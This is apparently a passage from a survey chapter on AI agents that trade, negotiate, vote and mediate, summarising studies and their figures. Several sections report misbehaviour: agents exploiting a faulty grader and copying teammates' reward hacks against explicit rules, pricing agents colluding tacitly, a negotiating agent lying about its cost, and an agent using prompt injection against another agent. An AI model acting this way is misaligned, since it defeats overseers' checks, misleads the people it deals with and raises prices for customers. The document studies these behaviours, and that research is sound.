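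A much larger set of negotiations suggests that style does matter. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote prompts for AI agents, which then conducted more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents, which asked questions and expressed gratitude, reached more deals and did better overall. Dominant agents tended to claim a large share of the value when they reached a deal. Such effects were harder to detect in Project Deal, because it had only 69 participants and every agent was a version of Claude.

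### Swapping books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is a more controlled follow-up. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books, which let the researchers check how accurately each agent had inferred its owner's tastes.

The typical agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, where guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also concludes that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners.

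Better trading rules would not have fixed that. Even the top trading cycles method relies on the rankings that agents submit. It gives an agent no reason to lie about its owner's taste, but the agent may still misjudge that taste. Interviewing owners for longer might have helped more than improving the trading rules.

Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did. According to a Financial Times report relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网科技's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), agents told to be ruthless still did slightly better, while some cooperative agents deliberately accepted books lower on their lists so that everyone would get one.

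### What should agents know about each other?

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether revealing more information helps when missing information limits a market. They used ten models in three kinds of market. In most of the experiments, copies of the same model played every role, and each agent's prompt told it to maximise its own gain. Agents knew only their own values, also knew a coarse fact about the others (such as how they ranked the goods), or knew everyone's exact values.

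In the first kind of market, two agents, A and B, exchange units of two resources, X and Y. Suppose A has two units of X and one of Y, and B has one of X and two of Y. A values each unit of X at 45 and each unit of Y at 55, while B values each unit of X at 95 and each unit of Y at 5.

| A gives | B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One X | One Y | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Two X | Two Y | 20 | 180 | 200 |
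| One X | Two Y | 65 | 85 | 150 |

In one market of this kind, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents, A and B, traded goods X and Y. They swapped one unit for one when each knew only its own values, and two for two when they also knew each other's rankings. When they knew each other's exact values, A got two units of Y for one of X. An agent in A's position can calculate that B still gains from this trade and will probably accept it. A's gain more than tripled, but the agents' combined gain fell by a quarter.

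On average, unlike in that conversation, Sonnet 5 did better with exact values than with rankings. Its share of the maximum total gain rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, and GPT-6 Luna's rose from 68.9% to 79.0%. GPT-6 Sol's share fell from 97.7% to 90.8%, and GPT-5.1's fell from 97.2% to 88.4%. Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly the best trades from rankings alone, so exact values mostly helped them claim more of the gain for themselves. With ten resources, good trades were harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models, including GPT-5.1.

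### Bargaining over one price

In the second kind of market, a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a price for one item. They may send two, four or six messages, and the last message can only accept or reject, so whoever speaks first also makes the last offer. Delay does not reduce the gain from trade, so backward induction predicts that with full information the first speaker will take almost all of it, however many messages there are.

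With two messages and exact values, GPT-5.1 behaved as predicted. Its sellers took 97.3% of the gain when they made the only offer and 0.4% when the buyer made it. With six messages, the first speaker's advantage shrank for most of the models, contrary to the theory. Erdogan and colleagues score an agreement from 0 to 1 by how evenly it divides the gain. GPT-6 Sol's average score rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six, about the score for a 71–29 split. Grok 4.7 stayed closer to the selfish prediction. Its sellers took 98.7% of the gain when they spoke first in six-message negotiations.

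Exact information could also make agreements more likely but less equal. When Grok 4.7 agents with six messages were told only that a profitable price existed, 80% of negotiations ended in agreement, and the average balance of those agreements was 0.89. With exact information, 100% ended in agreement, but the average balance fell to 0.17.

Disclosure helped most clearly when there was little to gain from trade. The researchers paired four of the models with one another in every combination, and all six pairings scored higher in these markets when exact values were disclosed. Private information does the most harm here because even a small exaggeration can make it seem that no price would benefit both sides. In one negotiation without disclosure, a Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.6. The seller falsely claimed that an offer of 25 was below its cost,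 then rejected a final offer of 26, and neither side gained anything.

### How full information can destroy trades

The third kind of market is a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer submits one bid and each seller one asking price, all at the same time. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A matched pair trades at the midpoint of the two prices if the bid is at least the asking price. The auction stops at the first pair whose bid is below the asking price. The table shows the share of the maximum total gain that each of five models achieved.

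| Model | Knowing rankings | Knowing exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Of the ten models, only Gemini 3.7 Flash did better with exact figures. The auction nearly always matched the right buyers with the right sellers, so the losses came from buyers bidding less than sellers asked. With full information, sellers played by every model set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers played by every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values.

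Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 20. If each is unsure of the other's figure, both have reason to be cautious, so the buyer might bid 65 and the seller ask 35, and they trade at 50. If both know the exact figures, the buyer may bid 40 because the seller would still profit, while the seller asks 60 because the buyer would still profit. They then lose a trade worth 60. Any price between 20 and 80 is an equilibrium if both name it, but they cannot discuss which one to name. Two robots that meet head-on in an aisle have the same problem, except that the buyer and seller also want different equilibria. A wider gap between the buyer's value and the seller's cost leaves more prices to disagree about. In markets where every worthwhile trade had a wide gap, full disclosure reduced the number of completed trades for nine models.

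These results are consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which doesn't imply that publishing the values will help under a particular set of rules. The rules matter a great deal here because each agent can name a price only once. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found that programs bidding at random, but never at a loss, captured nearly all the available gains in a double auction where they could keep submitting new prices, which lets agents that ask too much lower their demands.

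Another remedy is to give the information to a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues repeated some of the resource trades with a third copy of the model, which proposed a trade that each agent could accept or reject. Mediators that knew the exact values came close to the maximum total gain, whereas direct negotiation between agents worked better with rankings. The researchers gave these mediators the true values, but in a real market the mediators would have to ask the agents, which could gain by misreporting.

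The size of the effects is uncertain. The confidence intervals reflect differences between markets but not the variation from rerunning the same negotiation. All the models also ran with low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might make agents better at anticipating that their prices won't meet or at pushing for a larger share.

### Finding a seller

The agents in those markets already knew whom they could trade with. In 2025, Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents also had to search for businesses, ask them questions, compare their offers and pay. The strongest models came close to the best possible welfare when the search tool returned the right businesses. They did much worse with more realistic searches and more options.

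All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, so answering quickly was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as making a better offer. This bias gives market designers a reason to collect offers for a while before showing them to the customer's agent, as in a sealed-bid auction, where the order of arrival doesn't matter. Financial markets have faced a related race for speed. The remedies Aldridge surveys include frequent batch auctions, which gather orders over a short interval and clear them together.

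### Pricing agents that learn not to compete

Sellers' agents may also meet the same competitors every day, which makes the market a repeated game. In 2020, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published simulations of simple learning programs that set prices. In their main case, two programs sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Each round, both programs see the previous prices, and each chooses its own new price. They cannot communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

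If the game lasted only one round, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, and each seller would earn 0.22. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 on each. The researchers measured where the average profit $\bar\pi$ fell between the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

After training, $\Delta$ was typically between 70% and 90%. With four sellers it was still above half.

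The folk theorem allows this outcome. A seller whose competitor charges 1.92 could earn about 0.41 for one round by cutting its price to 1.66. If the competitor then charged 1.47 forever, the cut would be a mistake for any discount factor above about 0.4. The simulations used 0.95. The programs seemed to have learned a milder form of this punishment. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

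Critics doubted that real firms would see the same result, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that high prices can also result from programs that stop experimenting too early, without any learned punishment. Customers pay more either way, but making the programs experiment longer would help only if the high prices come from stopping too early.

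Language models do not need the long training. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer described a similar pricing task to copies of GPT-4 and asked them to maximise long-run profit. The prompts did not mention collusion, yet the agents reached prices well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Adding a statement that undercutting a competitor could increase sales led to lower prices, but they were still above the competitive level. A ban on instructions to collude would therefore not have prevented the high prices. Newer models may behave differently, since cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma varied so much between generations of models.

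### From test markets to open ones

Participants in Project Deal were volunteers who worked together, traded mostly cheap items and knew they would meet to hand them over. Some wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues. These conditions make the satisfaction they reported weak evidence about trade between strangers. The advantage of stronger models is more likely to carry over, because models were assigned at random and the advantage appeared without hard bargaining. In 2025, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues also found large differences between models in simulated consumer negotiations, where some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. The size of the gap in an open market is unknown, since people with more at stake might pay for better agents or check the deals themselves.

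The test markets were also largely closed to outsiders. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, distinguish agent markets by how separate they are from the human economy, and expect the ones now emerging to be highly connected to it. In connected markets, people can attack the agents directly. Wall Street Journal journalists talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Agents can also attack each other. In one of Vaccaro's negotiations, an agent tried to extract private information with a prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow someone else's instructions.

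The theorems of mechanism design do not cover such attacks, because they assume that an agent keeps pursuing its owner's interests whatever messages it receives. Anthropic has reportedly explored having users sign a document setting out an agent's task and rules. 凤凰网科技, citing the Financial Times's sources, reports that the company is also trying to work out how suspicious an agent should be of the agents it negotiates with, and how often it should check with its user. Project Deal's agents never checked with their users, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one the owner already had.

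## Experiments with language models that vote and debate

The agents in Project Deal each worked for a different person. Developers also have several language models answer the same question for one user, hoping the group will be right more often than a single model. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, identifies three main ways for the group to decide: taking a majority vote, talking until nobody disagrees, or leaving the choice to a judge.

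When a question has a correct answer, the jury theorem predicts that voting will help if the models are more often right than wrong and make their mistakes independently. In the experiments so far, voting has been good at removing a model's random mistakes but not those that all the models share. Letting the models talk before they vote often adds to the shared mistakes.

### Debate or vote?

In a typical debate, several agents answer separately, read each other's answers, revise their own for a few rounds and then vote. If the group beats a single agent, the improvement could come from the discussion or from the vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects by also counting the votes before any discussion. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks for groups of five copies of the same model.

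| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the immediate vote's lead over a short debate came entirely from an arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99%, compared with 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after five. On the other six benchmarks, the immediate vote and the two-round debate both averaged about 73%. For Llama, the immediate vote was still about 2.5 points ahead without arithmetic. A larger Qwen model did about equally well with either method on the two benchmarks tested.

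### Why debate leaves the average belief unchanged

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief as a list of positive weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, itself included. Suppose an agent's weights add up to $A$, its belief in the right answer is $p$, and it sees $n$ answers from agents whose average belief in the right answer is $\bar p$. Its expected belief after the round is

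$$\frac{Ap + n\bar p}{A+n}.$$

When identical copies all see each other's answers, $\bar p$ equals $p$, so the expected belief is still $p$. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value.

For example, suppose each of five copies gives the right answer a weight of 3 and a wrong answer a weight of 2, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers are right. Adding these answers to each agent's weights gives 6 and 4, so its belief in the right answer stays at 60%. If four answers are right, the belief rises to 70%; if only two are, it falls to 50%. Because all five agents update on the same answers, their beliefs rise or fall together. A vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, and a vote after one round of debate is right 66.7% of the time. The average agent is as reliable as before, but the agents'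 errors are no longer independent, so voting corrects fewer of them.

In the experiments, the average agent's accuracy stayed roughly the same from round to round, as the model predicts. The model does not explain why five debating Qwen agents did worse at arithmetic than one agent alone, which scored 81%. In the model, if agents lean towards the right answer, debate can reduce the gain from voting but should not make the group less accurate than a single agent.

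The paper also proves that a vote on the first answers becomes almost certain to be right as the number of agents grows, provided the right answer is the most likely one, even if its probability is below half. The guarantee applies only with more than $K/\Delta^2$ agents, where $K$ is the number of possible answers and $\Delta$ is the right answer's lead in probability over the next most likely. With four options and a lead of ten percentage points, the threshold is 400 agents. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, adding copies of the model makes the group more likely to be wrong.

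### When debate could help

According to the formula, an agent should gain from debate if the others are more reliable. However, Choi and colleagues show that a measure of the whole group's belief stays constant in expectation even when agents differ. A more important limitation is that the model's agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. If right answers come with better arguments, debate could move beliefs towards the truth.

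To see how much this might help, the researchers let any agent that gave the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, six points above the immediate vote. A real system cannot do this, because it would need to know the right answer. A practical substitute, in which agents keep an answer that matches the majority's, scored 76.3% after two rounds. This recovered most of the accuracy lost through debate but did not beat the immediate vote.

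Giving agents different roles had mixed results. On medical questions, a group including a "doctor" and a "psychologist" scored 84.2% after a two-round debate and 82.4% with an immediate vote. On school maths problems, a group with roles such as "mathematician" and "lawyer" scored 80.3% after debate and 93.7% with an immediate vote.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, tested discussion on 2,450 harder medical questions. A single agent scored 39.9%, a vote among five agents 41.1%, and a committee whose members read each other's answers 42.2%. The committee used more than twice as many tokens as the vote. A judge made the committee's final choice, so its extra 1.1 points over the vote may not have come from the discussion. Groups that talked for six rounds used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as a single agent, with no consistent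 gain in accuracy.

### Comparing decision rules

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compared consensus, a judge and several voting rules among Llama 3 agents. Agents can vote for any number of answers under approval voting, put them in order under ranked voting, and divide points among them under cumulative voting. Consensus worked best on tests of knowledge, while voting and judging worked better on tests of logic, possibly because an agent that remembers a fact can pass it on, whereas agents can accept a wrong step in reasoning as easily as a correct one. Agents did better when each wrote its own solution first, and long discussions hurt their results.

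In *EMS*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models from seven companies on five benchmarks. They found that the methods differed only slightly in accuracy but greatly in computation.

| Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 84.8% | 1 | 468 |
| Debate among the best three | 86.2% | 6 | 8,499 |
| Majority vote | 87.0% | 9 | 7,381 |
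| Vote weighted by past record | 87.3% | 9 | 7,381 |
| Majority vote that stops early | 87.0% | 5.8 | 4,123 |

The last method stops as soon as the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more votes than there are models left to ask. With nine models, five matching answers are enough. If the first five split 4–1, a sixth vote for the leader decides the vote, because the runner-up could then reach only 4 votes against 5. The system first asks the models that most often agreed with the group on similar questions. Those models are not necessarily the most accurate, but the order affects only how soon the vote ends, because the winner is the one a full vote would have chosen. The models do not see each other's answers, so early votes cannot influence later ones.

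### A judge for outnumbered answers

A vote picks a wrong answer when more agents give it than give the right one. Ji and colleagues calculated that their medical groups would have scored 13 to 14 points higher if they had always chosen the right answer when at least one agent started with it. When the most common first answer was wrong but another agent had the right one, the committee still chose the most common answer 73% of the time.

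The researchers then tested whether a judge could recover such answers. They had a language model rank the explanations in each of 81,390 sets of eight answers to 16,278 questions, then gave more weight to answers whose explanations it ranked higher. Suppose five of the eight answers are the same wrong answer and three are right, and the judge ranks the right ones first, second and fourth. If the weights run from $8^2$ for first place down to $1^2$ for last, the right answer gets $64 + 49 + 25 = 138$ points and the wrong one gets 66.

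A plain majority vote was right 63.8% of the time, and the best weighted votes were right 70.8% to 71.0% of the time. Simply taking the judge's first choice scored 69.0%, with gains over majority voting on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 4.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 4.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 5.9 |
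| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 7.9 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 10.6 |

The judge helped most when right answers were present but outnumbered. When more than five-eighths of a model's answers to a question were right, taking the judge's first choice was 3.2 points worse than voting. The judge's advantage also shrank as the sets of answers grew, from 13.5 points with two answers to no measurable advantage with 14 or more. When right answers were very rare, the judge ranked them below wrong ones more often than not. It still beat voting on those questions, but voting almost never selects an answer that rare.

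He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions, 39% of which ended in a 2–1 split. The lone model was right in about a quarter of these splits. GPT-4o, acting as judge, read the debates and overruled the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, which lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points. This is consistent with the larger study, because the majority was usually right and the judge therefore had more chances to do harm than good. A small statistical classifier, using features such as how often agents had changed their answers, did better, with 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones. But He and colleagues chose its cut-off for each benchmark using the same results on which they scored it, so the gain of 1.7 points is probably too optimistic.

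### Would models vote strategically?

Models that share a goal have no reason to lie when they vote on a factual question, but agents representing different owners may have one, because almost every voting rule sometimes rewards a false ballot (the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem). In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test of whether language models would find such ballots, but they have not yet published results for any model.

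The test has 600 small elections, and in half of them the model can get a better result by lying. Each election has five voters and three to five options, and the model knows everyone else's ballot. A program tries every ballot the model could cast to check whether it found the best one. For comparison, when a beneficial lie exists, a random ballot would be one 13% of the time under the Borda rule, 19% under approval voting, 22% under a rule that counts head-to-head wins, 27% under plurality and 30% under instant-runoff voting, which is single transferable vote with one winner.

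Real voters rarely know all the other ballots. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite work by Wesley Holliday, Alexander Kristoffersen and Eric Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections. When the networks had limited information about other votes, the Borda rule was relatively easy for them to manipulate and instant-runoff voting was relatively hard.

### Shared mistakes

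Voting among copies of one model can correct random slips because each copy slips in different places. Different models might also correct each other's misconceptions, but their mistakes overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of benchmarks and 60% on another. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

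This overlap can make a vote less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. If the errors of $n$ models have an average correlation of $\phi$, the estimate is

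$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\phi}.$$

For nine models with $\phi = 0.39$, this gives 2.2 votes, and adding more similar models could not raise it above 2.6. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was right 72% of the time, the same as its best member, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Many of the sentences divided people too, so some of these errors may be shared interpretations of ambiguous text.

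Correlations between pairs of models do not show how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. They never all fail if the number of wrong models is always even, but they all fail a quarter of the time if it is always odd. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that this joint failure rate limits how accurate any vote, or other method of choosing among the models' answers, can be. All 67 models in the study failed on 5.2% of one set of maths problems, more than twice the share their pairwise correlations predicted. Chen concludes that combining models rarely beats the best one on tasks with checkable answers, unless there is a good way to tell which model suits each question. Voting can still beat the best model, as the 2.2-point gain from Liu and colleagues' nine models shows. A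 developer may also not know in advance which model is best.

Shared misconceptions therefore break both of the jury theorem's conditions, independence and competence, just as misleading shared evidence does.

### Following the group

Agents that start out independent may stop being so once they see each other's answers. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave one agent the opinions of five others and asked it to make the final decision. Some of the five had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most of the models tested resisted one or two such advisers, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time when all five argued for the wrong answer. A single misleading adviser did more damage when its argument was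 longer.

Following five advisers who agree is sensible if they are honest and reached their views separately, but the deciding agent could not tell that these advisers did not meet those conditions. The main tests used older models such as GPT-4o, but a reasoning model was similarly vulnerable.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can copy misconduct as well as mistakes. Import AI (2026) describes a DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. A way to exploit it spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to pass the other 34.

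*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among agents. They involved 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program that would be checked by several tests, one of which was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, but in teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

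The rise from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of the teammate's example, because team members also read a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence and no teammates' work to copy, 44% of agents cheated. When Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, cheating rose from 44% with none to 96% with one. This effect is still large, and it undermines both of the jury theorem's conditions. Agents that read the same record make correlated errors, and each becomes more likely to be wrong than right, so a majority vote would approve the cheat.

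Rejecting the cheat only partly reduced copying. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the copying rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. Agents may therefore learn from the record how to cheat, as well as infer that cheating is allowed.

In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had accepted it before the warning. Cheating did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem,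 all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which models copy cheats may depend on the setting.

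## Experiments with people under rules or proposals made by AI

A rule for dividing money among people, or a statement meant to represent them, can't be checked against a right answer the way language models' votes on a factual question can, so researchers have to ask the people affected. In the experiments below, people mostly preferred what the AI system produced to the alternatives, though often by modest margins.

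### A sharing rule trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used reinforcement learning to look for a rule that people would vote for. Four people play ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, a "head" player receives 10 coins and three "tail" players receive between 2 and 10 coins each, the same amount for all three. Players put some of their coins into a fund, which grows by a factor of 1.6, and a rule divides the fund among them. The study used three familiar rules for comparison:

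- strict egalitarian: everyone gets an equal share;
- libertarian: everyone gets 1.6 times what they put in;
- liberal egalitarian: shares are proportional to the fraction of their coins that players put in.

Suppose the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail player contributes all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | Head player gets | Each tail player gets |
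|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Equal shares encourage free riding, as in the public goods games that language models played. The libertarian rule removes that problem but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player in this example ends the round with 8.9 coins but would have had 10 if they had contributed nothing. Real head players did not raise their contributions under this rule, so there was less for everyone to share.

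Training a rule on live games would have taken too long, so the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people's play in earlier games. These virtual players also voted. In pilot tests, votes had depended mostly on a player's payouts relative to their starting coins. If $x_A$ is the sum of these relative payouts over ten rounds under rule A, a virtual player prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(1.4(x_A - x_B))$. An extra 4 coins over the ten rounds therefore raises the chance of a vote from 50% to 80% for someone who starts each round with 4 coins, but only to 64% for someone who starts with 10. The researchers then trained another network to find a rule that would win as many of these votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest opponent in a simulated tournament.

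New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, without knowing which was which, and then voted for one. Each rule's chance of being used in the final rounds equaled its share of the group's votes. This is the same as following a randomly chosen voter, so nobody could gain by voting insincerely.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
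| Trained human referees | 62.4% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Rule trained on selfish simulated players | 57.2% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |

The learned rule was similar to the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule came from the more equal games. It won 64.5% of votes when everyone started with 10 coins. In the most unequal games, where the tail players started with 4 coins or fewer, it won 47.4%, which is not reliably different from half.

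The rule trained on selfish players shows why the human data mattered. It mostly paid the three tail players, who had three of the four votes. Real head players soon stopped contributing, which left the tail players worse off too. But when everyone started with the same amount, the two learned rules were about equally popular.

The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour, much less than the network, and earned £2 per vote. They were reluctant to give the head player a payout as low as the learned rule did, and they rewarded generous tail players too little.

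A rule trained to win a majority could exploit a minority. Koster and colleagues argue that this danger is less acute in their game because the poor outnumber the rich, as in real societies. They add that the training objective could include protections for minorities, but they did not test any. They present the method as a way to develop policies for people to consider, and reject the idea of "AI government".

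### Managing a shared resource

A later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), trained a network to maximise the total that players kept, instead of their votes. In its game, an allocator hands out units from a pool of 200 to four players. Each player keeps some and returns the rest, and the returned units grow by 40%. The pool cannot exceed 200 or recover from zero. If the allocator hands out everything, players must return 5/7 of it (about 71%) to refill the pool. If they return 60%, the pool shrinks by 16% a round and falls to 35 units after ten rounds.

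Equal allocation again encourages free riding. Under proportional allocation, players receive units in proportion to what they returned in the last round, so a player who once returns nothing gets nothing from then on. In the first experiment, 40 groups played up to 40 rounds under each of several rules:

- Under equal allocation, 5% of games reached the end with all four players still active.
- Under proportional allocation, 60% reached the end with at least one player active, but none with all four.
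- Under the learned allocator, 65% reached the end, more than half of them with all four. Players kept about 150% more in total than under proportional allocation, and the gains were more equal.

The learned allocator shared more equally when the pool was full. It typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. But its full policy was hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a formula that copied the main pattern. A fraction $w$ of the pool is divided equally and the rest proportionally, where

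$$w = (R/200)^{22}$$

and $R$ is the size of the pool. At 200 units, everyone gets the same. At 190, about a third of the pool is divided equally, at 180 about a tenth, and at 150 almost nothing.

With new groups, the formula produced about as much as the learned allocator and divided the gains more equally. A retrained network then produced more in total than the formula but again divided the gains less equally. Players still preferred the formula, which they judged fairer and easier to understand. The researchers had told them how the formula worked but had described only the network's goal, so the preference may be partly due to this difference in explanation.

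When groups played three games in a row, the amount they kept rose under the retrained network and fell under proportional allocation, so unfamiliarity with the game does not seem to explain the network's success. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks in which each participant is also a local pool. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, review this work alongside learned auctions and taxes.

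### Finding a statement that a group can endorse

An AI system can also propose words instead of payments. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to each other directly:

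1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats the process to produce several statements.
5. People rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks one. They criticise it in writing, the system produces revised statements, and they vote again.

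The second model learns to score drafts through a Bradley–Terry fit, as in RLHF, but it gives each draft a separate score for each person. An explicit voting rule then resolves the disagreements that RLHF would average into one set of rewards.

The Schulze method picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of majorities, where a chain's strength is its smallest majority. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 65% prefer C to A. A's strongest chain to B is the direct one, at 55%. B's strongest chain to A goes through C, at 60%, so B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, by 60% to 55%, and wins. With this method, unlike in RLHF, adding a near-copy of one draft does not change which of the other drafts can win.

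The experiments involved 5,734 people. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and picked one member of each group at random to write statements. The writer earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. People preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and neither they nor the machine could revise a statement after criticism. The comparison therefore does not show how the machine would do against a professional who can talk with the group.

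Groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, but did not change among people who only read and rated each other's opinions. Views converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from this kind of mediation, whether a person or an AI does it.

Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average. In an analysis of the text, minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the statements revised after criticism. The initial majority still grew in about 30% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%, so a process can draw people towards the majority even when its statements give the minority its full weight.

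Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. The groups again became less divided. Support for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly's results make it less likely that the main results depended on paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site. However, no policy depended on what the assembly agreed.

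### Representing a group with several statements

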